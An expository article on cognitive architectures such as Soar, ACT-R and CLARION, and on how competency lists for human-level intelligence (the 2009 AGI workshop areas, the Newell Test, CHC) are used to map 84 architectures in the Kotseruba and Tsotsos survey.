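# Mapping cognitive architectures onto the competencies of human-level intelligence

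## What a cognitive architecture is and why architectures are compared with human abilities

A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind, written as software. Its fixed set of memories, processes and control rules is meant to produce intelligent behaviour across many tasks. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have built such designs since the 1970s. Two of the oldest and most widely used are Soar, which Allen Newell and two of his students began around 1980, and ACT-R, which the psychologist John Anderson developed mainly to explain experimental data on human thinking. Because these designs aim at intelligence as a whole, researchers judge them partly by breadth. They list the abilities that a human-level mind seems to need, such as perception, memory, planning and language, and record in a competency map which of them each architecture has shown.

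### The architecture, its content and the agent

"Architecture" here means roughly what it does for buildings. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, compares a cognitive architecture to the floors, rooms and doors of a house, as opposed to the furniture and the people. The architecture determines which memories a system has and what form their contents take, while the contents change all the time. Learning adds to the contents but cannot alter the modules or the connections between them. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) includes this limit in its definition of an architecture.

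A cognitive architecture does nothing without content. *A Gentle Introduction to Soar, an Architecture for Human Cognition* (Lehman, Laird and Rosenbloom, 1996) expresses this as a formula, behaviour = architecture × content, and compares the architecture to a word processor, which offers a fixed set of methods for composing any number of documents. According to the Soar reference manual, Soar cannot solve any problem until someone adds rules for solving it. So "Soar solves Sudokus" is a claim about Soar plus knowledge about Sudokus.

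Soar plus that knowledge is an agent, and an agent may also contain components that are not part of the architecture. The standard example is Rosie, a Soar agent in development since 2011 that learns new tasks from a human instructor's typed or spoken English. Laird (2022) reports in *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* that Rosie has learned more than 60 games and puzzles and has controlled several mobile robots and a table-top arm. Mohan, Mininger and colleagues (2025), in *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction*, describe an early table-top version, which Laird dates to 2012. An overhead Kinect camera records a scene of foam blocks. Software outside Soar divides the scene into objects and measures the colour, size and shape of each one. The colour measurement is the average of the object's red, green and blue values. A classifier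 then compares each measurement with examples from earlier lessons and sends Soar a symbol, such as R43. Rosie learns from the instructor that R43 goes with the word "red".

Edwin Olson of the University of Michigan developed the robot and this perception system. Soar has a spatial-visual module, which holds the positions and shapes of objects and translates between them and symbols, but it has no perceptual system of its own for physical sensors. Rosie therefore relies on Olson's system to pick out a red block, which Soar cannot do alone.

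Mapping architectures onto abilities requires knowing whether an ability comes from the architecture or from custom work on one agent. Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2016), in *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research*, use Rosie to illustrate this problem and acknowledge that most publications give too little detail to settle it. They therefore credit each architecture with everything its agents have demonstrated. The available literature probably left them no alternative, but this policy tends to overstate what the architectures themselves contribute. Langley makes a similar complaint about robots running on Soar and ACT-R, whose sensing and movement modules were arguably never part of the core theories.

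Crediting an architecture with an agent's extra abilities is easier to defend when those abilities come from added knowledge. Laird points out that Soar has no special machinery for language, and that agents such as Rosie process sentences with ordinary Soar rules. If an architecture can support language given the right rules, it is fair to give it some of the credit. The case for doing so is much weaker when the ability comes from an added camera and classifier.

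### One decision cycle

Rule-based architectures run in short cycles. In each cycle, the architecture matches stored rules against the current situation, chooses an action and carries it out. The Soar manual works through a toy problem in which three blocks, A, B and C, sit on a table and the goal is to build a tower with A on B and B on C.

1. A description of the scene enters working memory, the short-term store. It consists of small three-part statements (an object, an attribute, a value) to the effect that B is a block, that B is on the table, and so on. On a robot these statements would come from the sensors.
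2. Every rule whose "if" part fits the description fires, and all of them fire in parallel. One rule marks a block as clear when nothing is on top of it. Others propose moves, which Soar calls operators. With all three blocks on the table there are six proposals, since each block could go onto either of the other two.
3. Further rules may attach preferences to the proposals, for instance that one is better than another or that one should be rejected. A fixed procedure reads the preferences and selects a single operator. The manual's program leaves all six moves acceptable, so Soar picks at random.
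4. Suppose the pick is "B onto C". Rules for carrying out that operator now rewrite working memory, so that B is on C, B is no longer on the table and C is no longer clear. An agent with a robot arm would send the arm a command and read the new positions from its sensors on a later cycle.

On the second cycle only three moves are possible: A onto B, B onto A, or B back to the table. Moving A onto B completes the tower, and a rule that tests for the finished tower then halts the program. Only one of the six opening moves, B onto C, is on this two-step route, so the program will usually make unnecessary moves before it finishes. A programmer could fix that by adding one rule that prefers the right move. This would add content without changing the cycle, which is part of the architecture.

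Soar may find no operator to propose, no basis for choosing between several, or no rule for carrying out the one it has selected. The manual calls each of these an impasse. Soar responds by opening a subproblem to find the missing knowledge, which it works on with the same cycle. *CogRec* (2025) describes a recommendation agent that, at an impasse, sends the situation to a large language model and stores the model's answer as a new Soar rule.

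*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) describes ACT-R as an architecture in which rules compete and one is selected each cycle. In Soar, the rules all fire and the competition is between operators. Laird says real-time behaviour requires cycles of about 50 milliseconds, and reports that Soar meets this requirement even with millions of items in long-term memory.

### Symbolic, emergent and hybrid designs

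The blocks program is symbolic, meaning that all its knowledge is in explicit statements or rules that a person can read. Kotseruba and Tsotsos credit symbolic architectures with excellent planning and reasoning. But they handle raw perception and changing environments poorly, and writing the initial rules takes a lot of work. *NL2GenSym* (2025) addresses this last problem by having language models generate Soar rules from descriptions in ordinary language.

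Emergent architectures resemble neural networks. They store knowledge in the strengths of connections among many simple units, and signals spread through the network from input to output. They adapt and learn well, but people cannot directly read what such a network has learned. Step-by-step logical inference is also awkward, and training on a new skill may damage an old one.

Hybrid architectures combine symbolic and non-symbolic processing, and they are the largest group in the survey. For example, a robot can recognise objects with a neural network and plan with rules. Laird says that keeping symbolic and spatial representations separate in Soar lets each use specialised processing, but the designer must then build an interface to pass information between them. There is no standard way to do this. The term "hybrid" covers designs as different as a symbolic planner with one vision module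 attached and DUAL, which is made of many small interconnected units, each with a symbolic and a non-symbolic part.

Researchers apply these labels inconsistently. ACT-R's developers call it hybrid and Soar's do not, although both architectures combine symbols with numerical quantities, and surveys have put the two in different categories. Developers had labelled only 34 of the 84 architectures that Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined. The two reviewers used their own rule, which counts anything other than an explicit symbol (such as a probability, a pixel or an activation level) as non-symbolic and therefore classes Soar as a hybrid.

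### From Newell's complaint to several hundred architectures

The case for building whole minds goes back to a conference commentary, *You can't play 20 questions with nature and win* (Newell, 1973). Newell praised the experiments he had just heard about but said he could not see how they would fit together. He listed 59 phenomena that psychologists were studying and 24 either-or questions they hoped to settle, such as whether mental processing is serial or parallel. The questions never seemed to get settled, and he doubted that thirty more years and 300 more excellent papers would change this.

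He attributed the problem to people being programmable. The same person can do the same laboratory task by quite different methods, depending on goals, background knowledge and small details of the set-up. Experimenters therefore learn little about the mind's fixed mechanisms from a result unless they know which method the person used. A theory that covers only one task places few limits on what that method could be.

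Newell suggested several solutions. Psychologists could replace flow diagrams, which leave the control of the process vague, with complete models that perform the experimental task. They could take one complex activity, such as chess, and explain all of it. Or they could build a single program that takes instructions for many different tasks and performs them all. A variant was a program that would take a standard intelligence test, such as the Stanford-Binet. Of these proposals, the single-program approach is the one that leads to competency maps, because it tests a theory by the range of things one system can do.

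Soar was Newell's own attempt at a unified theory of cognition. *Précis of Unified theories of cognition* (Newell, 1992), which summarises his 1990 book, describes how he applied Soar to quick reactions, typing, memory, logic puzzles, sentence comprehension and a task from child development. He admitted that the treatments varied in depth and adequacy. He presented Soar as an example of a unified theory and wanted several rivals, because he thought cognitive science was not ready for a single theory.

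*Soar and the case for unified theories of cognition* (1995) objected that Newell had not dealt with the difficulties faced by the grand psychological theories of the 1930s. It also raised the problem of irrelevant specification. A program needs thousands of details to run, many of which are not part of the theory, so it can be unclear which details a successful simulation supports. The article did not conclude that unified theories were impossible.

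Kotseruba and Tsotsos found 195 cognitive architectures named across 17 surveys, catalogues and searches, and estimated the total at around 300, with at least a third of the projects active. But only a handful explicitly pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the breadth and level of human ability. Others are narrow, such as MusiCog, which deals with music, and ARDIS, which inspects surfaces for defects. Some surveys list Cyc, a large store of facts whose developers make no claim about general intelligence, and Langley thinks that many systems presented as cognitive architectures do not meet the definition. More recently, the vocabulary of cognitive architectures has spread to programs built around language models, notably through *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which uses Soar as its model of how memory and decision-making fit together.

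### Two aims, and two questions about an ability

Some people build cognitive architectures to explain human thought, and others build them to create machines that can do a wide range of things. Lieto, Bhatt and colleagues (2017) argue in *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in General Artificial Intelligence* that both kinds of work should continue, because the first serves science, the second serves engineering, and each may be able to borrow from the other.

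The aims call for different evidence, as two Soar projects show. One models people taking the Remote Associates Test, in which the answer to "swiss", "cake" and "cottage" is "cheese". Laird judges the model by how closely each problem's difficulty for Soar tracks its difficulty for people, and reports a very close fit (R² of 0.98, where 1 is perfect). A model that solved every problem instantly would be a worse theory. The other project, TacAir-Soar, used more than 8,000 rules to fly simulated US Air Force missions in training exercises. Its purpose was to fly the missions, and resemblance to a pilot's thinking was useful so far as it made the simulated pilot behave realistically.

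Yet both aims lead to the same list of abilities. A theory that covers memory but not language explains at most part of the mind, and Newell argued that parts developed separately may not fit together. An engineer who wants a general-purpose machine needs the full list because a missing ability will eventually stop the machine. Kotseruba and Tsotsos add that, because nobody agrees on a definition of intelligence, it may be more workable to treat it as a set of competencies and check which ones a system demonstrates.

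Comparisons of architectures with human abilities can assess coverage or proficiency. Coverage is whether any system has shown an ability at all, however poorly. Proficiency is how well a system performs, usually compared with people. Coverage is much easier to establish because a reviewer can look for a published demonstration. Measuring proficiency requires a common test, and developers have mostly run their architectures on tasks they chose themselves.

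Laird rated Soar on fifteen abilities and gave eight a "yes", five a "partial" and two a "no" (a sense of self and a large stock of common-sense knowledge). After forty years of working on Soar, he does not take these ratings to mean that it is well past halfway to a general agent, because he writes that showing an ability exists does not show that it is broad enough for one. Under a stricter standard, many of the eight "yes" ratings would drop to "partial". For example, Rosie, an agent built in Soar, learns tasks well when a person guides it closely but gets very little further without that guidance.

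The ratings also depend on how strict the rater is. Newell rated Soar on some of the same items in 1990. He gave it a "no" for language, which Laird raised to "partial" because agents like Rosie can handle restricted English. Laird lowered the rating for learning from "yes" to "partial", even though Soar had gained new learning mechanisms since Newell's rating, and explains that he is a bit stricter about what counts.

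## Lists of the competencies human-level intelligence requires

Newell and Laird rated Soar against lists that came from Soar's own developers. A comparison of many architectures needs a list that rival projects can accept, and the best-known one grew out of a workshop on AGI at the University of Tennessee in October 2009. It appears in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) and has 14 competency areas, each with four to seven sub-areas. Kotseruba and Tsotsos later drew on it for their survey.

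### Fourteen areas from a workshop

The workshop participants had no agreed definition of general intelligence. They adopted a practical goal from Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, which was to build general-purpose systems that could learn to do most of the jobs people are paid to do. Before the meeting, participants had submitted scenarios, or settings where a machine might show human-like intelligence, such as a preschool or a stranger's kitchen. Each scenario had its own tasks, and tasks from different scenarios were hard to compare, so the list of competencies provided common headings for them.

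| Competency area | Sub-areas |
|---|---|
| Perception | vision, smell, touch, taste, hearing, cross-modal, proprioception |
| Actuation | physical skills, tool use, navigation, proprioception |
| Memory | working, episodic, implicit, semantic, procedural |
| Attention | visual, auditory, social, behavioural |
| Reasoning | induction, deduction, abduction, physical, causal, associational |
| Planning | tactical, strategic, physical, social |
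| Learning | imitation, reinforcement, dialogue, media such as books, experimentation |
| Communication | gestural, verbal, musical, pictorial, diagrammatic, language acquisition, cross-modal |
| Social interaction | communication, appropriateness, social inference, cooperation, competition, relationships |
| Emotion | perceived, expressed, control, understanding, sympathy, empathy |
| Motivation | creating subgoals, affect-based, deferred gratification, altruism |
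| Modelling self and other | self-awareness, awareness of others, relationships, self-control, theory of mind, sympathy, empathy |
| Building and creation | construction with objects, new concepts, verbal invention, social organisation |
| Quantitative | counting, small-number arithmetic, comparing quantities, measuring with simple tools |

Proprioception is the sense of where one's body is. Abduction is reasoning from evidence to its most likely explanation. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what someone else believes or wants.

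Adams and colleagues thought cognitive science could not yet supply anything like a complete list of competencies, and they called their own approach intuitive rather than rigorous. They gave no argument for listing 14 areas rather than ten or twenty. They recommended surveying a wide range of abilities before choosing any tests, because researchers who start from one test environment tend to pick only the tasks that suit it.

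They also declined to put the areas in order, since any official order would have favoured one group of researchers over another. Researchers in developmental robotics, who model their robots' learning on infants, usually start with perception and movement and leave language for later, while those who work from logic tend to do the reverse.

### From a competency to a test

To test a competency such as "modelling self and other", which nobody can score directly, the workshop's method was to choose a sub-area, place it in a scenario, define a task there and attach a metric to the task.

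One worked example tests theory of mind in a virtual preschool, where the AI system controls a character who plays and talks with others. Ben puts a red ball in a red box while Sam is watching. Sam leaves the room, and Ben moves the ball to a blue box. When Sam comes back, Ben asks him where the ball is, and the tester asks the AI system where Sam *thinks* it is. A system that tracks only the ball will answer "the blue box". To give the right answer, "the red box", it has to track what Sam believes separately from what is true.

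Adams and colleagues wanted a metric for every task, numerical if possible, but did not specify one for this task. The obvious choice is the share of correct answers over many versions of the story with different people, objects and containers. With two boxes, however, guessing is right half the time, and a system that always names the original box would get a perfect score without understanding anything about Sam. The set therefore has to include stories in which Sam stays in the room and sees the ball move, so that the right answer is the blue box. Psychologists already give tasks of this sort to young children, so the machine's results can be compared with the children's.

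Other scenarios involve learning unfamiliar video games from the screen, sound and score alone, working through a school reading curriculum, and retelling a film in words. The most demanding is the coffee test, based on Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's doubt that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. In the workshop's version, the robot must knock at the front door, explain itself to a householder with no special knowledge of robots, find the kitchen and the equipment, make coffee to the householder's taste and serve it in another room. It may ask questions, but nobody may physically help it.

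This errand involves at least five of the 14 areas. The robot uses communication when the householder points down the hall, actuation when it avoids the furniture and the cat, and social interaction when it has knocked at the wrong door. If parts of the coffee maker are missing, it needs reasoning, because a drip pot works without its lid but a percolator does not, and it may have to learn that by watching. Adams and colleagues estimated that most ten-year-olds could pass after a week of practice in different homes. The test's drawback is that a failure to bring coffee does not show which competency was lacking, whereas a wrong answer about Sam's ball has a fairly small set of likely causes.

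### Newell's criteria and the Newell Test

Newell published two slightly different lists of 13 criteria for the human mind, in 1980 and 1990, and explained them only briefly. In 2003 John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, who were developing ACT-R, condensed them to 12, added a way of judging each one and called the result the Newell Test. They applied it to ACT-R and to classical connectionism, the school of neural-network models that took shape in psychology in the 1980s.

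| Criterion | How to judge it | Connectionism | ACT-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible behaviour | Can it compute almost anything, with human-like lapses? | Mixed | Better |
| Real-time performance | Can it respond as fast as people do? | Worse | Best |
| Adaptive behaviour | Does its behaviour serve a purpose in the real world? | Better | Better |
| Vast knowledge | How does performance change as knowledge grows? | Worse | Mixed |
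| Dynamic behaviour | Do its agents cope with a changing environment? | Mixed | Better |
| Knowledge integration | Can it make everyday inferences and analogies? | Worse | Mixed |
| Natural language | Is it ready for a language test? | Better | Worse |
| Consciousness | Can it explain what conscious and unconscious processes are for? | Worse | Worse |
| Learning | Does it cover the varieties of human learning? | Better | Better |
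| Development | Can it account for how children's abilities grow? | Better | Worse |
| Evolution | Does it bear on how the mind evolved? | Worst | Worst |
| Brain | Do its parts correspond to parts of the brain? | Best | Worse |

Each column of grades ranks one theory's results against its other results, with one "best", four "better", two "mixed", four "worse" and one "worst". Readers therefore can't compare grades across a row to decide which theory is better, or use them to judge how well either theory does overall. The grades are only a guide to where each theory needs work. Anderson and Lebiere had originally given ACT-R letter grades. After reviewers persuaded them to add connectionism, they thought it made no sense to grade their own theory in competition with someone else's.

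ACT-R did best on timing because every processing step in the architecture has a stated duration, so every model built on it predicts response times. It was weak on language. ACT-R models covered fragments of it, such as parsing and metaphor, and the developers did not know whether the architecture could process sentences at human speed. Connectionists had a more coherent account of language, but their networks had trouble with large amounts of knowledge because new learning could overwrite old.

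Taatgen (2004), in *Poppering the Newell Test*, argued that the Newell Test emphasizes the areas a theory should cover when it should try to exclude false predictions. This is a serious problem for psychology because a theory loose enough to fit any result could meet all 12 criteria without explaining anything. It matters less to an engineer, who may not care whether a machine predicts human errors. Taatgen thought Newell's list could still serve as the basis of a stricter test. Verschure (2004) objected that the test does not require an architecture to be self-contained, and judged that ACT-R and connectionism both fail this requirement.

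### Abilities and properties of the design

Anderson and Lebiere described the first nine of Newell's criteria as things an architecture must achieve, and the last three (development, evolution and the brain) as constraints on how it achieves them. A machine could in principle do everything a person does without having grown up or evolved, and without resembling a brain.

Anderson and Lebiere had to rewrite one of the nine, Newell's sixth criterion, to fit that description. It was originally the use of symbols and abstractions. They thought he had confused a mechanism with the job it does, so they replaced it with the ability to combine different pieces of knowledge, by whatever means. The original wording would have counted against connectionism from the start, since connectionists deny that the mind works with symbols of Newell's kind.

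Laird and Wray (2010), in *Cognitive Architecture Requirements for Achieving AGI*, deliberately wrote a list of design requirements. They began with eight characteristics of the environments, tasks and agents that matter for human-level intelligence. The environment is complex and changing, for example, other agents affect how things turn out, and the agent has limited computing resources and a long existence. From these they derived twelve requirements, which Adams and colleagues adopted with one change:

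- R0: new tasks do not require anyone to reprogram the agent.
- R1: the architecture realises a symbol system.
- R2 to R5: it can represent and use knowledge tied to a particular sense, large and diverse bodies of knowledge, knowledge of differing generality, and diverse levels of knowledge.
- R6: it can hold beliefs that do not depend on what it currently perceives.
- R7 and R8: it can use rich, hierarchical knowledge about control, and metacognitive knowledge, meaning knowledge about its own thinking.
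- R9: it supports both bounded and unbounded deliberation.
- R10 and R11: its learning is diverse and comprehensive, and also incremental and online, so that it learns bit by bit while it acts.

Some of these requirements follow easily from the starting points. In a changing world, an agent must sometimes act at once and sometimes has time to think, which is a reason to include R9. R1 is harder to derive from the environment alone. It is the same commitment to symbols that Anderson and Lebiere removed from Newell's list.

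The twelve requirements do not match the 14 areas one to one. A system in the virtual preschool needs R6 to remember a ball inside a closed box, and also for planning, navigation and most conversation. Answering the question about Sam correctly takes language, memory and reasoning as well as R6. An architecture could meet all twelve requirements on paper before anyone had used it to build a working agent.

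Adams and colleagues changed R0. Laird and Wray had required a "fixed structure for all tasks", in line with the usual definition of an architecture. Adams and colleagues wanted to allow for systems that grow, perhaps changing their structure dramatically, as long as the system, not the programmer, makes the changes. Their version is also easier to check from outside, because an observer can give the agent a new task and see whether anyone has to change the code.

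Ron Sun, who developed the CLARION architecture, is mainly concerned with psychological realism. His *Desiderata for cognitive architectures* (2004) proposes features that future architectures should have to model minds realistically in their natural surroundings. Several are kinds of realism: ecological (suited to everyday activity in a natural environment), cognitive (true to human psychology) and bio-evolutionary (continuous with animal intelligence). Others concern design, such as modularity, or the general character of behaviour, such as reliance on routine. Unlike Adams and colleagues, Sun does not give perception and language separate headings.

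Checking an item like cognitive realism means comparing a model with experimental data. In *From Hybrid Systems to Hybrid Cognitive Architectures*, Sun compares the CLARION architecture with people learning to control a simulated system, presented in one version as a sugar factory. The output at each step is P = 2W − P₁ + N, where W is the person's input, P₁ the previous output and N random noise. People find the rule hard to put into words but improve with practice. CLARION has an implicit level, which learns by trial and error, and an explicit level of rules. Four groups of people had different training. On the sugar version, CLARION came very close to the group with no special training (1.92 against 1.97) and was less close to the group taught a simple rule (4.80 against 4.00). When Sun left out either of two methods for learning rules, the model's mean squared error rose from 0.113 to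 at least 0.285. This supports the claim that the two levels work together in the mind, but it adds only one control task to the list of things CLARION can do.

A competency map therefore needs a list of abilities. Lists of design properties can instead suggest what an architecture may lack when its agents keep failing at something. Langley, Laird and Rogers (2009), in *Cognitive architectures*, discuss the capabilities an architecture should support separately from the properties of its internal organisation.

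### Abilities derived from test scores

Psychologists who study individual differences derive the list of abilities in Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory from correlations among large numbers of people's scores on mental tests. Kyllonen, in *Taxonomy of cognitive abilities and measures for assessing artificial intelligence*, traces the approach to Charles Spearman, who noticed in 1904 that people who do well on one cognitive test tend to do well on others. Spearman explained this with a single underlying quantity, the general factor or *g*, which influences scores on every test to some degree.

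Factor analysis is the method for finding such quantities. Suppose there are four tests, two verbal (vocabulary and reading) and two spatial (mentally rotating and folding shapes). A test's loading is its correlation with a factor. If *g* is the only factor the tests share, the correlation between any two tests equals the product of their loadings. If every loading is 0.7, every pair should correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Now suppose the two verbal tests correlate at 0.70, as do the two spatial tests, while each verbal-spatial pair still correlates at 0.49. The single factor then leaves 0.21 of the correlation unexplained within the verbal pair and within the spatial pair. The analyst accounts for this by adding narrower verbal and spatial factors, which become candidates for distinct abilities.

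Real studies do this with dozens of tests. Louis Thurstone found seven "primary mental abilities" among college students in 1938, including word fluency, number facility and perceptual speed. Later researchers showed that his results and Spearman's were compatible if the factors formed a hierarchy. John Horn and Raymond Cattell divided the general factor into fluid ability, which is mainly reasoning, and crystallised ability, which *More than just 1 g* describes as knowledge, largely acquired through culture, and skill in applying it. John Carroll then reanalysed 460 sets of test data gathered over almost a century. His 1993 scheme has *g* at the top, eight broad abilities below it and many narrow ones below those. According to the SAPA Project, Horn and Carroll both attended a meeting about the Woodcock–Johnson tests, a commercial battery, where people quickly saw how similar their theories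 were, and the two theories were later combined as CHC.

Carroll relied partly on his own judgement to decide which factors from different studies were the same. The number of broad abilities ranges from eight to 16, depending on the version. Kyllonen reports complaints that CHC includes too many abilities on little evidence, and that it groups recalling facts with producing new ideas, although only the second is creative. A rival scheme with verbal, perceptual and image-rotation factors fits some datasets slightly better. Kyllonen still thinks CHC may be a good enough basis for a justifiable list.

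Ryutaro Ichise of Japan's National Institute of Informatics proposed in 2016 to use CHC to compare cognitive architectures. He argued that every architecture has its own set of components and nobody knows whether any set is sufficient for general intelligence. CHC was written for people, so he translated it into computing terms. He separated the factors that can be treated as stored data from those that can be treated as processing, and identified four ways to measure them. In *A Cognitive Architecture for Dialogue Agent Based on the CHC Model*, he applies this to the six narrow abilities that make up crystallised knowledge. General knowledge, vocabulary and grammar are data, measured by how much of each a system has. Understanding words, understanding speech and expressing ideas are processes, measured by how accurately the system performs them.

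He then designed an agent whose components each correspond to a factor, so in principle each component can be scored separately. If a person tells the agent to pick up a big red block, the word-understanding process looks up "red" and "block" in the vocabulary store and puts the results in working memory. The speech-understanding process works out what the request means, reasoning checks that the move is possible, and the expression process produces a reply. In 2017 the design had not yet been implemented, and it left vision, movement and reward for later.

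### What would make a list valid

Kyllonen wants a list of abilities to be comprehensive but short, with minimal overlap between items. None of these lists meets both criteria well.

Comparing the lists reveals omissions. Carroll's eight broad abilities include two kinds of mental speed, which the workshop's 14 areas leave out. The workshop included emotion, motivation and social interaction, which are missing from Carroll's eight, and Kyllonen proposes adding emotional intelligence and collaboration to the human taxonomy. Laird and Wray list metacognition as a separate requirement, but it appears in the 14 areas only as self-awareness and self-control. Laird and Wray regarded their requirements as necessary but not yet sufficient for human-level intelligence. Adams and colleagues thought that most likely neither their own list nor Laird and Wray's was necessary or sufficient. That caution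 seems right for a list that isn't derived from a theory. Such a list can reveal a gap in a system that fails an item, but a system that passes every item may still lack a competency that nobody listed.

The workshop's list has the plainest overlaps. Sympathy and empathy come under both emotion and modelling self and other, and communication is both a separate area and a part of social interaction. These overlaps do little harm when the list is used as a source of ideas for tests, but they matter when the areas are counted, as Adams and colleagues did when they suggested 25, 50 and 90 per cent of the areas as rough marks of progress. A system that is good at reading other people's feelings would then be credited twice for the same ability.

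The items in CHC overlap because they are correlated in people. Scores in mathematics, reading and science on PISA, the international school test, correlate at 0.8 to 0.9, so a pupil's mathematics score is a good predictor of the other two. There is no reason to expect the same correlations in machines. IBM's Watson beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but missed an easy question about Chicago's airports. It is safer to test a machine on every item than to infer some results from others.

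Lists based on human abilities may also fit machines badly. The workshop's list includes smell and taste, although many useful kinds of intelligence do without them. One of its tasks for episodic memory requires a robot to recall events with unusually large or small rewards much more accurately than events from random moments. People's memories may well work that way, but a robot that remembered everything perfectly would fail. Ichise's measure for general knowledge, by contrast, is too lenient, because a program could score highly by storing an encyclopaedia it cannot use.

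Another difficulty with CHC is that factor analysis detects an ability only through differences between people. If nearly all adults do something equally well, their scores barely vary, so there is almost nothing to correlate and no factor appears. Most people are about equally good at recognising a cup from an odd angle and walking through a cluttered room, but both have been hard for robots. A list built from human test scores is therefore likely to omit some of the abilities that are hardest to build into machines. The workshop's intuitive list does better here because it includes vision, navigation and tool use whether or not people differ in them.

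## How 84 architectures were mapped onto the list

The best-known map of real architectures against the workshop's 14 areas comes from a survey with two versions. *A Review of 40 Years of Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba, Avella Gonzalez and Tsotsos, 2016) covered 86 architectures and more than 700 projects built with them. Kotseruba and Tsotsos's revised version of January 2018 covers 84 architectures and more than 900 projects. It contains a chart with a row for each architecture and a column for each of 11 competency areas. A cell is grey where published work shows the ability and blank where it does not.

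### Choosing the architectures

Earlier surveys were much smaller. A bibliography from the University of Bremen (2021) lists three, published between 2007 and 2010, that covered 14, 17 and 20 architectures. Most surveys also covered the same systems. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found 195 architectures in their 17 sources, but a small group, including Soar, ACT-R, CLARION, ICARUS and EPIC, appeared repeatedly, while the rest had only brief entries in online catalogues.

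They cut the 195 to 84 by keeping architectures that met four conditions:

- The developers call their system a cognitive, robotic or agent architecture.
- A working implementation exists, whether or not the code is public.
- The system has mechanisms for perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning.
- It has several peer-reviewed papers and practical applications that go beyond simple illustrations.

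Kotseruba and Tsotsos relaxed some of these conditions for very new projects. They left out mainly philosophical designs, such as Marvin Minsky's Society of Mind, and large brain simulations, which work at too low a level to match to abilities like planning. They also left out deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, because its techniques solved separate practical problems and did not form a unified framework. The map therefore omits networks that, as they acknowledged, already equalled or beat people at recognising faces and playing simple video games.

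In other respects the reviewers were inclusive. Laird does not count toolkits for building agents as cognitive architectures, because toolkits make no theoretical commitments. The reviewers thought few systems apart from Soar and ACT-R would meet his conditions. They included Pogamut, a toolkit for creating characters in the video game Unreal Tournament 2004.

The third condition required an architecture to have something in five of the map's 11 columns (perception, attention, action selection, memory and learning), so grey cells in those columns are partly a result of the selection. The other six columns (reasoning, metareasoning, motivation, actuation, social interaction and creativity) are more useful for telling architectures apart. The entry conditions were not very demanding. The survey counts symbols typed at a keyboard as perception, and almost half of the 84 architectures have no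 vision.

### From published projects to grey cells

There were no results from the workshop's scenario-based tests for the 84 architectures, so Kotseruba and Tsotsos looked at which areas were represented in published applications. They searched the literature for projects, sorted them into ten types of application, such as robotics and games, and recorded the abilities involved.

The 2016 version defines a project as a particular piece of work completed with the architecture and backed by a publication, software or a video. It excludes mock-ups, partial results and tests of a single algorithm isolated from the rest of the architecture. This is a reasonable safeguard because, as Kotseruba and Tsotsos point out, agents in this field often demonstrate only some of the abilities claimed in the theory.

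Other choices made the rows fuller. The reviewers credited each architecture with its agents' custom additions, treated successive versions as one architecture, and assumed that the newest version kept earlier abilities unless they found evidence against it. Soar and ACT-R have changed a great deal over the decades, so one row can combine a result from the 1980s with another from 2016, even if no single version has produced both.

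Alexei Samsonovich, who also helped create the workshop's list, had used a quite different method for a catalogue he published in 2010. The developers of 26 architectures supplied extended descriptions of their own systems under common headings. Each entry has a short overview, a diagram of the main parts, a list of features such as types of memory, attention and consciousness, and notes on learning, applications, scalability and limitations. The same information is online as a comparative table.

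Developers know things that outsiders cannot find in the papers, such as whether an ability belongs to the architecture or to one agent. But they also have an interest in making their own entry look complete, and two developers may mean different things by "attention". Kotseruba and Tsotsos thought the catalogue useful for bringing separate research communities together and matching up their terminology, but found its format poorly suited to comparison. In their own method, the same reviewers judge every architecture, which should make the rows more consistent. However, the reviewers depend on what people chose to publish, and Kotseruba and Tsotsos complain that technical details are often incomplete or missing. Only about a third of the projects have released their code, so outsiders usually cannot check those details themselves.

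### Eleven columns from fourteen areas

Kotseruba and Tsotsos started from the workshop's list but changed it considerably.

| Area on the workshop's list | Place in the map |
|---|---|
| Perception, attention, memory, learning, reasoning, social interaction | A column each |
| Actuation | A column, for the ability to send motor commands to a real or simulated body |
| Motivation | A column, for internal influences on the choice of action |
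| Building and creation | A column with a new name, "creativity" |
| Planning | No column; part of action selection |
| Emotion | No column; one of the influences on action selection |
| Modelling self and other | No column; theory of mind comes under metareasoning in the text |
| Communication | No column; language is a type of application |
| Quantitative | No column |
| Not on the list | New columns for action selection and metareasoning |

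Nine of the workshop's areas have a column in the chart, five do not, and two columns are new. The chart also leaves out the workshop's sub-areas. For example, the four kinds of planning all fall within a single cell for action selection.

"Creativity" is narrower than the workshop's area of "building and creation", which included putting physical objects together. The only examples of this that the reviewers found were toy problems, such as stacking blocks with a robotic arm, so they looked only for results that people would regard as both new and creative, such as a piece of music.

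The exclusion of quantitative skills is harder to defend. Kotseruba and Tsotsos left them out because few architectures had demonstrated any, but a competency map should show such gaps. Their footnote also gives examples from nine architectures, while creativity kept its column with only seven. The quantitative examples include a robot running on DIARC that counted the faces in a room, the child-sized robot iCub, which counted on its fingers, and models built in Soar, ICARUS and Teton that did multi-column subtraction.

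Losing the communication column matters more, because language is central to most ideas of human-level intelligence. The chart instead covers language in the bar beside each row. The bar's length shows the number of applications, and its coloured segments show their types, two of the ten being natural language processing and interaction with people. A reader can see from the bars that someone has used an architecture for language work, but not which architectures lack the ability. Counting grey cells to judge how complete an architecture is therefore leaves out language.

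### Soar's row

The rows are ordered by number of applications. Soar comes third, after ACT-R and a family of neural networks called ART, and the survey describes the work behind much of its row. For perception and actuation, it describes robots that recognise objects by barcodes attached to them, and robotic arms that stack blocks and play board games. Action selection and memory are part of Soar's basic cycle. Programs for tic-tac-toe and the Eight Puzzle, a sliding-tile game, demonstrated reasoning and learning in the 1980s, and a later agent used the game Liar's Dice to test whether learning from rewards would work in a large domain. For social interaction, the survey describes agents that take instructions in ordinary language.

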